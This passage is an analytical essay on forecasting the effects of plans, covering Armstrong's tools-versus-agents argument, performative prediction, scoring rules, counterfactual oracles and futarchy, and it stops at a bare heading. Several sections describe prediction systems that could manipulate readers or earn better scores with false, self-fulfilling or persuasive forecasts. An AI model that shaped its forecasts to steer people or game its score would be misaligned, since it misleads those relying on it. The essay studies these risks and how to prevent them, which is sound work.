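In *Tools versus agents*, Stuart Armstrong developed the case against tools by suggesting that a system listing plans might keep predicting how people would react to the list and changing it accordingly. The only stable list might then contain a single plan so attractive that nobody could refuse it. Commenters on the post mainly discussed whether a plan's score should include such reactions, and one used the example of asking for a sturdy bridge.

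Suppose the system can propose a plain bridge or a handsome one. The council will build the plain bridge with probability 0.3 if the system proposes it, and the handsome one with probability 0.9. Otherwise it builds nothing.

| Proposal | Chance of a sturdy bridge if the council is made to build it | Chance of a sturdy bridge if the system proposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.95 | 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285 |
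| Handsome | 0.70 | 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63 |

The argument for counting people's reactions to a plan is that it does no good unless they carry it out. One commenter argued that the consequences of producing a plan depend mainly on how the planner's operators judge it. He added that counting their judgement could make plans more reasonable, because operators would reject a monstrous plan, so it would score badly.

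The objection is that the score would then reward persuasion. If better pictures of the handsome bridge made the council certain to build it, the score would rise from 0.63 to 0.70 although the bridge was no sturdier. Another commenter defended Karnofsky's tool on similar grounds, saying that it only reports which plans would score highest and does not try to make the score come true. The first commenter replied that this depends on how one defines the score. If the definition leaves out reactions, it is harder to say what makes a plan good, because the natural way to judge a plan is by its consequences.

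The causal forecast mostly settles this disagreement. It includes the consequences of adopting the plan, which makes it a natural measure of quality, but leaves out the chance that people will adopt it, so a more persuasive report doesn't score higher. The system should give the council the figures 0.95 and 0.70, and the council can decide whether it wants a plain bridge.

This does not remove readers' reactions altogether, because people who adopt a plan can still abandon it. Armstrong imagines a plan to kill the people on a list one by one. Its operators would stop after a few deaths, so the plan would achieve little and score badly. In his view, a tool would favour plans that people never want to stop, or want to stop only when it is too late. A causal forecast of starting the plan has the same weakness. A forecast that assumes people complete every step avoids this, but may describe something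 they would never do.

Armstrong also worried about plans to which the system assigns zero probability of adoption. Conditioning on adoption is then undefined, so the system could give almost any forecast for such a plan. The causal forecast is still well defined, but it can never be checked against an outcome if nobody adopts the plan.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default will charge a high interest rate, and the high rate makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) use this example of a self-fulfilling forecast in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

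A forecast conditional on adoption can be self-fulfilling by changing which firms adopt the plan, even if it has no effect on firms that have already adopted it. Suppose that boards of firms in crisis adopt the rescue plan with probability 0.8 regardless of the forecast, while boards of healthy firms adopt it with probability 0.1 if the published survival rate for adopters is below 0.7, and with probability 0.8 otherwise. If the system publishes 0.57, most adopters are in crisis and 57% of adopters survive. If it publishes 0.77, many healthy firms adopt as well and 77% of adopters survive. Both forecasts are correct, so a system that publishes 0.57 will find no error when it checks its records, even though 727 of a thousand firms survive after that forecast and 748 would have survived had it published 0.77.

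There may also be no correct figure to publish. Suppose instead that half of healthy firms' boards adopt the plan whatever rate is published, while boards in crisis adopt with probability 0.9 if the published rate is at least 0.75 and 0.1 otherwise. If the planner publishes 0.75 or more, most firms in crisis adopt and the actual rate falls to 0.70, but if it publishes a lower figure, few do and the rate rises to 0.90. The causal forecast is 0.77 in both cases, because neither the published figure nor the mix of adopters changes what the plan does for a given firm.

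Perdomo and colleagues' framework describes how a prediction model changes the data it will later face. With θ for the model's settings, they write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from using the model, and note that one can read this as the result of the intervention do(θ). The *performative risk* is the model's average error on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = E_{Z∼D(θ)} [error(Z; θ)].

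Developers usually retrain a model on the data the last version produced. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining would leave it unchanged, and *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if small changes to the model have small enough effects on the data and the error measure is well behaved. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close together.

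They need not be the same, as an example with a biased coin shows. A signal before each toss favours heads or tails, and the coin also leans towards whatever the model predicts. With particular numbers for the two influences, suppose the model announces probability 0.5 + θ for the favoured side, and the true probability is

0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2θ.

The stable model has θ = 0.25 and correctly predicts a probability of 0.75. A model with θ = 0.33 has a lower average squared error (0.183 compared with 0.188), even though it predicts 0.83 when the true probability is 0.77. Its exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the average error by more than the exaggeration adds. Developers who select a model for low error may therefore select it for its influence on events.

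Retraining until nothing changes avoids this exaggeration here, but it doesn't guarantee good predictions in general. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where methods for finding stable models result in the highest possible performative risk. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the field's aim as finding algorithms that produce models that work well on the data those models induce.

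### What a conditional forecast can fix

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, define a forecast F of an outcome Y as correct if

F = P(Y | do(F)),

meaning that the forecast matches what happens once someone has issued it. In one of their examples, a forecast of many Covid infections leads a government to impose social distancing, which prevents the infections, while a forecast of few infections leads it to do nothing, and infections spread. No single forecast is correct. But the forecaster can say that there will be few infections with distancing and many without it, and this pair of forecasts is correct whatever the government does.

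The remedy works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the government's decision and nothing confounds the decision with the outcome. Boeken and colleagues call the outcome *forecast-invariant* when its probability given the decision does not depend on the forecast. They prove that if one knows only the causal graph, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the decision blocks every path between the forecast and the outcome.

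The rescue plan fails this test because crisis is a confounder. The published figure and a crisis both influence adoption, so holding adoption fixed creates an association between them, just as the auditors' warning did between bold directors and weak markets. The survival rate among adopters therefore moved with the published figure. The system can avoid this by forecasting separately for firms in crisis and other firms, or by giving the causal forecast. Neither works if the report affects survival in another way, such as by alarming suppliers who read it.

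Even when a correct forecast exists, rewarding accuracy may not produce it. A *scoring rule* rewards a forecaster according to the forecast and the outcome. Under a good rule, such as the Brier score, which deducts the squared error, an honest forecast ordinarily gets the best average score. Boeken and colleagues show how this fails when someone acts on the forecast. In an example they adapt from earlier work, one action succeeds with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25, and the reader takes whichever action is forecast as more likely to succeed.

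| Forecast for the better action | Forecast for the worse action | Action the reader takes | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (honest) | 0.25 | Better | −0.25 |
| 0.20 (false) | 0.25 | Worse | −0.19 |

The false forecast earns more because failure is easier to predict than a fair coin toss. It also halves the reader's chance of success, and nobody discovers the lie because nobody tries the better action. Boeken and colleagues prove more generally that if readers may respond to forecasts in any way, no ordinary scoring rule always gives the best score to a correct forecast, except trivial ones such as a fixed payment. This holds even for forecast-invariant outcomes.

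One of their solutions is to pay the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the reader, plus a small bonus for accuracy. The bonus has to be smaller than the difference in value between the actions, which is 0.25 here if success is worth 1. With a bonus of 0.2 times one minus the squared error, the honest forecast earns

0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65

on average, and the false one earns 0.41. The proof assumes that the reader always takes the action with the best forecast. This solution also gives up some of what Karnofsky wanted from a tool, because the system's score now depends on results in the world. If its report could influence those results in some way other than through the reader's choice, the score would reward that influence too.

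Their other solution removes the reward for making events predictable. If the true probability is p and the forecast is f, the average squared error is

(p − f)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is the forecaster's mistake, and the second is unavoidable error. Whoever pays the forecaster can estimate the second term from two or more outcomes of the same action and leave it out of the penalty. The coin model then receives the smallest penalty when it reports the correct 0.75. In the example with two actions, lying no longer reduces the penalty, but it doesn't increase it either, because the false forecast concerns an action that the reader never takes. Someone would have to try that action to detect the lie. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that forecast-invariance, on which much of their theory relies, may be hard to justify in practice.

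### An oracle whose answer nobody reads

Another approach is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, Armstrong (2019) describes a *counterfactual oracle* that does this. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. A mechanism sometimes erases the oracle's answer before anyone can read it, and the oracle's task is always to give the best prediction for the case where the answer is erased.

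Let h be the history so far, e the event of erasure, o the next observation, and p and p′ any two predictions. If the erasure works, then

P(o | h, e, p) = P(o | h, e, p′).

An erased prediction cannot influence what follows, so the observation is equally likely whatever the oracle predicted. The prediction therefore doesn't have to account for its own effects, and there is only one correct answer. This equality fails if information leaks, for instance because an engineer reads the prediction before the mechanism erases it.

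Armstrong suggests comparing this prediction with one that does not assume erasure, to see how much the prediction could be manipulating people. For the rescue plan, the two predictions are 0.66 and 0.73. The difference of 0.07 is the report's effect on survival, but all of it comes from boards adopting a useful plan. The comparison can therefore reveal influence, but people still have to judge whether it is harmful.

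The method has a more serious limit for planning, because the oracle cannot use it to rank plans. If the mechanism erases the report, no board learns of the plan, so the forecast is 0.66 however good or bad the plan is. Asking the oracle to assume both erasure and adoption would not help much. The only boards to adopt a plan they had never read about would be those that had thought of it themselves, and they may be unusual in other ways.

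To forecast the plan's effects, the oracle needs the separate assumption that someone makes the firm carry the plan out:

P(survival | e, do(adopted)) = 0.77.

Erasure doesn't train the oracle to forecast a plan's effects, because when its answer is erased, nobody carries out the plan and there is no outcome to compare with the forecast. The oracle has to estimate those effects from a causal model or from experiments, and the people asking have to specify how the firm would come to adopt a plan it never received.

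Armstrong also describes a way of ignoring only some of the effects of an AI's action. With a for the action, â for a default action, b for the effect that should not count and S for the score, the AI chooses the a that maximises

Σ_b P(b | â) E[S | b, a].

(All the terms also depend on the history.) The action can still improve the outcome directly, but the formula keeps b at its usual frequency under the default. Suppose that a frank report on the rescue plan would alarm a firm's suppliers with probability 0.5, while a bland default report would alarm them with probability 0.1. Firms adopting the plan survive with probability 0.5 if suppliers are alarmed and 0.9 if they are not. The frank report then gets a score of

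0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.86.

The score therefore does not reward the system for wording its report to keep suppliers calm. But the actual survival rate for firms after the frank report would be 0.70, and a board should know this before it lets the system publish. A developer can use the 0.86 figure to choose between plans, but the report should not present it as a prediction.

### What the training data leave open

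A developer who intends a system to give one of these forecasts may not know which one it has learned to give. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle trained on historical data, in which its own predictions never affected anything. Predicting what will happen and predicting what would happen if nobody saw the answer therefore give the same results on every training example. Low training error cannot show which of the two the oracle will predict once people act on its answers.

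Records from before the system existed cannot distinguish between the forecasts of 0.66 and 0.73 for the rescue plan, because they contain no board that adopted a plan because this system recommended it. They may contain other people's plans, and a model that fits them well will learn how adopters fared, including the errors that come from imitating people who had information the model lacks.

The choice matters most when several forecasts would each prove correct. Rubi and Johannes give the example of a trusted oracle that predicts the stock market. If it predicts a rise, people buy and prices rise. A predicted fall would also come true, because people would sell. An oracle that takes account of its own influence has to choose between these predictions, and one that seeks accuracy may choose whichever makes the world most predictable. Rubi and Johannes would prefer an oracle that ignores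 the consequences of its predictions. They think such an oracle is unlikely to arise by default, and say nobody yet knows how to make it more likely.

Developers could train a counterfactual oracle by hiding a small random share of its answers until the outcome is known, and updating the model only on those cases. This supplies the examples that historical data lack, but it is slow and expensive. People may also reword a question whose answer was hidden and ask it again. If they act on the second answer, the outcome no longer shows what would have happened without the oracle.

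A second oracle can cause the same problem. Suppose two companies each ask their own counterfactual oracle to predict the price of computer chips. Each oracle predicts the price as if nobody will read its own answer but people will read the other's. If the two answers would be similar, hiding one changes the market little, so both oracles may predict a self-fulfilling price. Rubi and Johannes conclude that avoiding this would require predictions about a world in which no oracles can exist, and they know of no way to train a system to make them.

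Armstrong's comparison suggests a modest check on a finished planner. An examiner could ask it what fraction of firms will survive if every board receives its report, and what fraction will survive if the report is destroyed unread. Answers of 0.73 and 0.66 would indicate that the planner accounts for the report's effect on boards. If both answers are 0.66, the planner may be ignoring that effect, or it may be predicting that boards will ignore the report, so the examiner should also ask how many boards it predicts will adopt the plan.

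## What conditional prediction markets measure

A board can get a forecast from people who bet on the result instead of asking an AI system. In a *prediction market*, traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise, so a contract's price serves as a forecast of the event's probability. A conditional prediction market refunds every bet if its condition, such as the adoption of a plan, isn't met. A *decision market* is a set of conditional markets, one for each option, whose prices guide or determine the choice.

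In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson traces decision markets to an article he published in 1999. He later extended the idea to government and called it *futarchy*. Voters and their representatives would choose a measure of national welfare, and the government would adopt a policy if traders expected welfare to be higher with it than without it. Critics have objected for years that prices in these markets do not measure what a policy would cause.

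### Why traders price the evidential forecast

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a firm survives, with a refund if the firm does not adopt the rescue plan. A trader who pays x for it can expect a profit of

P(adopted) × [P(survival | adopted) − x].

The refund adds nothing to this profit, so the trader breaks even when x equals P(survival | adopted), regardless of how likely adoption is or what the causal forecast is.

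A trader who ignored this would lose money. In the earlier example of a thousand firms, the causal forecast of survival with the plan was 0.77. Someone who bought one contract on each firm at that price would get refunds on the 620 firms that did not adopt the plan. The other 380 contracts would cost about $293 and pay $217, $1 for each adopter that survived. Traders would push the price down to 0.57. Contracts refunded if the firm does adopt the plan would trade at 0.82. Both prices are correct, but a board that compares them will reject a plan that raises the average chance of survival by 11 percentage points.

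An exchange can produce the same prices without refunds. Hanson's 2002 slides illustrate this with the question of whether moving troops would lead to war. The exchange splits $1 into two claims, one paying $1 if the troops move and the other paying $1 if they stay. It can then split each claim again according to whether war follows. The price of "move and war" divided by the price of "move" is the probability of war given that the troops move. A trader who pays with "move" claims loses nothing if the troops stay, because those claims would have been worthless anyway. He can also use the "stay" claims from the same dollar to bet on whether war follows if the troops stay.

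The prices may be imprecise if the bets take a long time to settle. *Experiments with Futarchy*, an article from the newsletter of the play-money betting site Manifold, points out that traders could earn interest elsewhere. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a war starts within five years, but refunds the purchase price if a certain candidate loses the presidential election. The candidate has an even chance of winning, the contract trades at $0.50, and savings accounts pay 4% a year. In five years, $0.50 in savings would grow to about $0.61. The contract's expected return would match that only if the probability of war given the candidate's victory were about 0.72. A trader who is sure that this probability is 0.70 therefore has no financial reason to buy the contract and push its price up.

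### An election that makes no difference

*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015), by the blogger Anders_H, uses an imagined American election to show how conditional market prices can mislead voters. Hillary Clinton is running against Jeb Bush, and voters want to know whether electing Clinton, whom Kim Jong-un hates, would make a North Korean nuclear attack more likely. Kim may lose power to a more peaceful rival. There are seven equally likely states of the world, each of which determines whether an attack happens, regardless of who wins the election.

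| Kim | Winner if nobody intervenes | States | States with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in power | Clinton | 2 | 1 |
| Stays in power | Bush | 2 | 1 |
| Loses power | Clinton | 1 | 0 |
| Loses power | Bush | 2 | 0 |

The probability of an attack would be 2/7 whether someone made Clinton or Bush president. But an attack happens in one of the three states of the world in which Clinton wins and one of the four in which Bush wins, so the evidential forecasts are 1/3 and 1/4. The forecast for Clinton is higher because her victory is a sign that Kim is still in power. A contract paying $100 if Clinton wins and an attack follows is worth $14.29, and one paying $100 if she wins is worth $42.86, so the ratio of their prices is the evidential forecast of 1/3. Voters who wanted to avoid an attack would choose Bush because of these prices, although everyone in the example knows that the choice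 doesn't affect the chance of an attack.

A reader objected that people would know Kim's fate by election day and could take it into account. The chance of an attack would then be 1/2 or zero, whoever won. Anders_H replied that the problem arises when traders bet first, news about Kim comes later, and people vote after hearing it.

He also considered asking traders about the confounder. The exchange would run a separate market on an attack for each combination of winner and fate for Kim, and voters would combine the prices by back-door adjustment. He thought this impractical because ten yes-or-no confounders would create 1,024 situations to cover for each candidate, and nearly every market would end in refunds. Traders might also disagree about which confounders mattered. One commenter replied that the number of markets need not grow so fast if the causal graph has few arrows, but did not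 know how to ask traders for the right quantities. Dynomight disliked a similar proposal to use four markets to separate the effect of dismissing a chief executive from the effect of a recession, because adjusting for exactly the right variables is usually hard.

In 2017 Caspar Oesterheld put the objection in terms of decision theory, arguing that futarchy implements evidential decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, for instance, the prices would favour taking one box. A commenter on *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* thought this comparison could mislead. Evidential and causal decision theory recommend the same everyday choices, but evidential and causal prices for those choices often differ. This is probably because traders know less than the people deciding. A trader outside a firm learns about its condition from the board's decision, whereas the board already knows it.

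### When prices decide which bets stand

A natural remedy is to base the decision solely on the prices, so that no board or electorate acts on information of its own. Anders_H thought this would work in theory. Dynomight has argued since 2022 that it can introduce a new distortion, because whether trades are refunded then depends on what the traders find out.

The distortion is easiest to see when someone else does the selecting. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested a market in which readers he had banned from commenting would write justifications, and traders would bet on whether he would reinstate each reader if he read the justification. Dynomight supposes that an assistant with excellent judgement passes on only the justifications with at least an 80% chance of success. Traders will then pay at least 0.80 for every contract, even for a terrible justification, because they get their money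 back if the assistant rejects it.

In 2025 Dynomight gave a similar example with a bent coin. Suppose the coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 20% of the time or one that lands heads 60% of the time, so the overall chance of heads is 40%. A contract pays $1 for heads. Before the flip, someone scans the coin to measure its bend and refunds the contract if the chance of heads is below 50%. The bet then stands only if the coin is the 60% one, so the contract is worth $0.60. Now suppose there is no scan, and the contract is instead refunded if its market price closes below $0.50. If other traders know more about the coin, a closing price above $0.50 is still some evidence that the coin is the 60% one.

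Commenters found a gap in the argument's step from the scanner to the market. Suppose a trader who knows nothing special about the coin accidentally bids its price up to 0.51 just before the close. She set the price herself, so she cannot infer from it that someone has discovered a good coin, and she should sell. More generally, a trader whose own bid would make the bet stand has a reason to bid what she thinks the coin is worth if flipped. Dynomight accepted this for a trader who knows hers will be the last bid, but worried that everyone would then wait until the last second to bid.

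### Two coins on Manifold

Dynomight also described a case with two coins, and a Manifold user called Bolton Bailey turned it into a real market. The rules were:

- Coin A lands heads 60% of the time.
- Coin B is a trick coin that always lands the same way. There is a 59% chance that it always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails.
- Traders learn which kind of coin B is 24 hours before the markets close.
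- At the close, only the coin with the higher price gets flipped. Its contracts pay $1 for heads, and traders in the other coin get refunds.

Before the reveal, coin A had the better chance of landing heads. But as Dynomight had predicted, coin B traded at a higher price, rising fairly quickly to about $0.90. Another user created more markets based on the first pair to try to correct the prices, but the large gap remained.

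The refunds explain why. Suppose a trader buys B at price x before the reveal. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, B will win the flip, and the trader will gain 1 − x. If B always lands tails, traders will probably sell it, A will win the flip, and the trader will get a refund. Let q be the chance of a refund if B is all tails. The trader breaks even when

0.59(1 − x) − 0.41(1 − q)x = 0,

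which gives

x = 0.59 / (1 − 0.41q).

B is worth $0.59 with no chance of a refund and $1 with a certain refund, because the trader then can't lose. A q of just over 4% is enough to make B worth more than A. If traders cared only about their average profit and were sure that B would be chosen for the flip if it was all heads, a price of $0.90 implies a q of 84%.

The 84% is inferred from the price, not observed directly. A single market with one reveal cannot show how often traders would sell B below A after bad news. Dynomight acknowledged that the prices reflected causation by the time the market closed. Following these rules is a good strategy if traders respond correctly to the reveal, because the chance of heads is then 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60, or about 84%, compared with 60% for always flipping A.

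The early price would have misled only someone who acted on it before the reveal, and doing so would have lowered their chance of heads by one percentage point. The loss could easily be larger. If B had only a 30% chance of being all heads, the same q of 84% would give it a price of $0.73, and someone who chose the higher-priced coin before the reveal would halve their chance of heads.

Dynomight then changed the rules so that the distortion could last until the markets close. Each day, the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, the markets close at once. If it is 2, the organiser reveals whether coin B is all heads or all tails. Otherwise nothing changes. The markets are as likely to close before the reveal as after it. If B is all tails, its buyers get refunds only if the reveal comes first, so q is 1/2 and B is worth about $0.74. If the markets close first, B gets flipped although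 A is slightly better. If B had only a 45% chance of being all heads, it would still be worth $0.62. In the half of cases where the markets close first, B would then be flipped even though its chance of landing heads is 15 points lower than A's.

*Experiments with Futarchy* accepts that the original market failed to give meaningful probabilities, but calls the set-up artificial because traders knew the exact odds, one option's true nature came out before the market closed, and the prices of the two contracts alone determined the choice. Exact odds are rare in politics or business, but important news often comes out between an early forecast and a decision, so the second feature is ordinary.

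### Can a different payout rule help?

In 2025 Dynomight proved that the market's organiser cannot remove the distortion by paying traders differently as long as a low price always leads to a refund.

Let x be the price a trader pays, Y the final market price and Z the outcome, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The payout can be any function f(x, Y, Z), except that the trader gets x back whenever Y is below some cut-off c. Her expected payout is then

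E[f(x, Y, Z)] = x P(Y < c) + P(Y ≥ c) E[f(x, Y, Z) | Y ≥ c].

The right-hand side does not depend on how the coin would land in the cases where the price ends below c. Suppose two traders both think the price has an even chance of reaching c, and they hold the same beliefs about price and outcome if it does, including a 60% chance of heads. One thinks the coin would have a 20% chance of heads if the price stays below c, and the other thinks 50%. Their overall forecasts for heads are 40% and 55%. But they expect the same payout from any bid under any rule, so no rule gives them a reason to bid differently.

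The proof requires that the price have some chance, not necessarily an even one, of ending below c, and that the two traders agree completely about price and outcome above c. Dynomight at first assumed only that they agreed about the average outcome above c, but strengthened the assumption after a reader pointed out that a payout could depend on more than the average. In discussion, Dynomight thought the proof could also cover a cut-off that varies, such as the price of another coin.

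Nobody sees how an unflipped coin would have landed, so no payout can depend on that. The same difficulty arises with firms that refused the rescue plan. The theorem does not cover markets where an unpopular option sometimes goes ahead anyway, such as by lottery. It also does not show that the prices will favour the wrong option. A decision maker needs the best option to have the highest price, which is possible even when no price equals a trader's overall forecast. The theorem does not apply to a trader who already knows that the price will end above c, because she has no chance of a refund.

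### Price, information, decision

Hanson's reply concerns this last case. He calls the problem decision selection bias and says he has considered it since 1999. In his view, it arises only when traders set a price, new information then appears, and someone uses that information to decide. He agrees that prices in both of Dynomight's coin markets are greatly biased and that taking them at face value would be a mistake, but he thinks practical decision markets can avoid this order of events.

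His reasoning fits the back-door criterion. The evidential and causal forecasts agree if the price already reflects all the information behind the decision, but they can differ if some of that information appears after trading or only the decision maker has it. The election, the rescue plan and Hanson's diagram of the chief executive are all examples of the second case.

He recommended two precautions in a 2006 paper. People who have access to the decision maker's information should be allowed to trade, so that their knowledge affects the price. The decision maker should also announce the timing of the decision just beforehand, so that traders at that point need not worry about later news. On Overcoming Bias he adds that the decision should depend on prices over a short, known period. The organiser should pay more for information just before that period, he writes, to draw out anything traders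 might otherwise hold back.

If nobody knows when the decision will come, Hanson suggests running a market just before each time it could be made, with waiting as an extra option. In the version with random closing, traders would bet each day on flipping A now, flipping B now or waiting. No news could come between the price and an immediate flip, so A would be worth $0.60 and B $0.59. If waiting still left an even chance of a flip before the reveal, it would be worth about $0.72, the average of $0.60 and $0.84, and would correctly have the highest price.

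These precautions answer the coin examples well, but they will be harder to apply elsewhere. Directors who are allowed to trade on what they know about their company can also profit by making whichever decision suits their bets. A billionaire who secretly plans to ruin a company has no reason to reveal his plan by trading. In an election, millions of voters act on information that no organiser can collect, although prices on the eve of the vote would reflect the public news. Hanson's timing rule also requires decision makers to ignore anything they learn after the price is set, so they would need to run the market again if important news arrived.

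A later contest on Manifold used a fixed decision time. A user called Tumbles played a best-of-seven match of rock, paper, scissors against the site's traders. He locked in his move before each round's market opened, and at 4:20 pm the traders' side played whichever option had the highest price. Contracts on that option paid out if the traders' side won the match, and contracts on the other options were refunded. Tumbles could trade early in a round but not in its last 12 hours. The traders' side won 4–3. This is very weak evidence that the method works, since players choosing at random would win half of these matches.

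### A bronze bull and a bailout

One critic of futarchy argued in January 2026 that Hanson's precautions fail because traders can create a confounder themselves. In the critic's example, someone proposes a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. The bull would slightly lower national welfare, but traders believe that only a country in good economic health would approve such a waste, so they bid up the price of welfare given approval. The bull is then approved, although every trader knows that it is harmful. Conversely, if traders see approval of a bailout as a sign of coming crisis, prices can favour rejecting it even if it would help.

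The critic's model has two states of the economy, good and bad, with welfare W_G and W_B if the government does nothing. The gap between the two prices is

(W_G − W_B) × [P(good | approved) − P(good | rejected)] + E(effect | approved).

The first term measures what traders can infer about the economy from approval, and the second measures the policy's effect. Suppose good and bad times are equally likely, and welfare is 100 in good times and 80 in bad times. The bull lowers welfare by 2, and traders expect it to be approved with probability 0.7 in good times and 0.3 in bad times. A bailout adds 5 in bad times and nothing in good times, and traders expect it to be approved with probability 0.3 in good times and 0.7 in bad times.

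| Policy | Forecast | Welfare if approved | Welfare if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bull | Market price | 92 | 86 |
| Bull | Causal forecast | 88 | 90 |
| Bailout | Market price | 89.5 | 94 |
| Bailout | Causal forecast | 92.5 | 90 |

In both cases the prices favour the wrong decision. According to the critic, the traders' beliefs are arbitrary but self-fulfilling. If they thought that only desperate countries built bulls, the prices would favour not building one. Economists call such a result a *sunspot equilibrium*. The critic expects the problem to be worst when traders are most uncertain about the economy, which is when a market should be most useful for pooling what they know.

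The model's weakness is that it assumes the link between approval and good times instead of deriving it from trading. If prices determine the decision, approval can signal good times only if good news raises the price given approval more than the price given rejection. But the bull lowers welfare by 2 in any economy, so good news should raise both prices equally. Suppose that by the close all traders agree on a probability r of good times. Expected welfare is then 78 + 20r with the bull and 80 + 20r without it. It is lower with the bull whatever r is, and traders learn nothing new from the bull's approval.

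A self-fulfilling belief can also survive if everyone feels sure that the bull will win and thinks that only a disaster could stop it. With r at 0.5, the price given approval is 88. Welfare without the bull would average 90, but the price given rejection can stay at 80 because everyone expects refunds on those contracts, so nobody loses money by mispricing them. A trader with enough money could profit by buying the rejection contracts until their price passed 88. The bull would then lose, and contracts bought for between 80 and a little over 88 would be worth 90 on average. A small trader couldn't do this alone. The critic's claim that such a belief leaves nothing to exploit therefore seems too strong, though the belief could last in a market without large traders.

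The critic also claims that these beliefs persist because they help traders profit from private information. On this account, a trader who learns that times will be bad can concentrate on the contracts given rejection, which are likely to stand, and avoid tying up money in bets that end in refunds. In the model, however, these beliefs lower that trader's average profit. If approval has nothing to do with the economy, the price given rejection is 90, and selling a contract at that price earns 10 with probability 0.5, an average of 5. If traders link approval to good times, the price is only 86, and selling earns 6 with probability 0.7, an average of 4.2. The contract is more likely to stand, but the lower price more than offsets this. Traders can also avoid tying up money if the exchange splits each dollar as in Hanson's slides, which lets them use it in both markets.

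The bailout is a more realistic problem because it is more useful in bad times. If it also had a small cost, a well-functioning market would lead to its approval mainly in bad times, so weeks before the decision, traders would treat approval as a sign of a weak economy. The early prices could then favour rejection, as they do for the rescue plan, even if the bailout would help. By the close, if traders agreed about the economy, the two prices would differ only by the bailout's expected effect, so a government that used those prices would decide correctly.

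This defence of futarchy depends on how much traders learn from each other before the market closes. If much of their knowledge stays private, each still has to guess what approval would reveal about the others' knowledge, and prices can be biased even at the close. The critic accepts that the bias shrinks when traders are well informed. Neither side has measured the size of the bias in practice, and Hanson said on Overcoming Bias that he hoped to run laboratory experiments.

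### Ford's feature markets

Ford ran internal prediction markets in the mid-2000s, which the economists Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied in *Corporate Prediction Markets*. Employees bet on whether possible new car features would attract enough interest from customers if Ford tested them in conventional market research. Such research is expensive, and Ford hoped the market prices would help it choose which features to test.

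Features with high prices did about as well as their prices implied, but those with low or middle prices did much worse than theirs implied. No feature whose contract traded below its starting price reached the required level of interest, though traders seemed not to expect this.

The critic who proposed the bronze bull suspects decision selection bias. An employee might think an in-car vacuum cleaner was a silly idea, but reason that if Ford paid to test it, managers must know something in its favour. This would push the price above what the employee's own opinion of the feature would justify. The explanation is plausible but incomplete. If managers did choose well, the features they tested should have succeeded about as often as the prices implied, but the low-priced ones never succeeded.

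The records may explain the discrepancy. Ford later told Cowgill and Zitzewitz that it never showed some of the features to customers, and that it may have reversed the bets on those features instead of settling them at zero. If the data count these features as failures, the prices will look too optimistic even if traders were right about every feature that Ford tested. The refunds would also have weakened any reason to sell, because an employee who correctly thought a feature was hopeless would gain nothing if Ford agreed and never tested it.

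Ordinary optimism about the company's ideas could produce the same pattern. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to know which of the low-priced features Ford tested. If it tested many of them and all failed, traders were too optimistic or wrongly trusted the managers' choices. We can't learn much about the traders' judgement from the figures if Ford tested hardly any. About halfway through, Ford also stopped settling these markets on customers' reactions, because employees could have worked out from the payouts which features it had tested and how well they had done. From then on, traders were betting on each other's opinions, so the prices were no longer useful as forecasts.

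## Randomising adoption and what it costs

Ford could have learned more from its markets by testing a few features chosen at random, regardless of their market prices. If only bets on those features had counted, employees could not have treated a test as a sign that managers liked the idea. The same approach works for other plans. If a random draw decides which firms adopt the rescue plan, adoption is not evidence of their condition, and both forecasts are 0.77.

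The draw has to be independent of everything else that bears on the outcome, including anything the board or the forecaster knows. A fair coin does not guarantee this. Suppose each board tosses a coin but tosses once more if it dislikes the result, and that boards in crisis want the plan while healthy boards do not. Boards in crisis then adopt with probability 0.75 and healthy boards with probability 0.25, so survival among adopters is

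(0.4 × 0.75 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.95) / (0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25) = 0.65.

The chance of adoption can differ from one half, as long as it is the same for every firm. For example, a lottery that picks the plan one time in a hundred also gives 0.77.

In Newcomb's problem, suppose a random draw decides whether to take one box or both. If the predictor can't foresee the draw, the million is equally likely to be there whichever option is drawn, so forecasts based on such draws favour taking both boxes. If she can foresee it, they favour taking one, because the million is there only when the draw selects one box.

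### Deciding a few cases at random

Hanson and others have suggested deciding a small share of cases by lot, such as 5% or 1%. How much this helps depends on which bets stand. Suppose that the market keeps its usual rule, under which all bets on adoption stand if the firm adopts the plan for any reason. Let a be the probability of adoption in given circumstances, and let a coin toss replace the usual decision in a share e of cases. The probability becomes

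a(new) = (1 − e)a + e/2.

The e/2 term is the same in all circumstances, so the lot only multiplies the difference between adoption rates by 1 − e. A 5% lot weakens the link between crisis and adoption by 5%. The rescue plan's adoption rates change from 0.8 and 0.1 to 0.785 and 0.12, and the forecasts barely change.

| Share of decisions made by lot | Survival given adoption | Survival given no adoption |
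|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| 5% | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| All | 0.77 | 0.66 |

The plan looks helpful only if the lot decides more than about 69% of cases. The critic who proposed the bronze bull makes this argument against randomising, and it is correct for this scheme. In the earlier example, the bull's price was 6 points higher given approval than given rejection, and the lot would have to decide three-quarters of all cases to remove that difference.

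### Refunding every bet unless the lot decides

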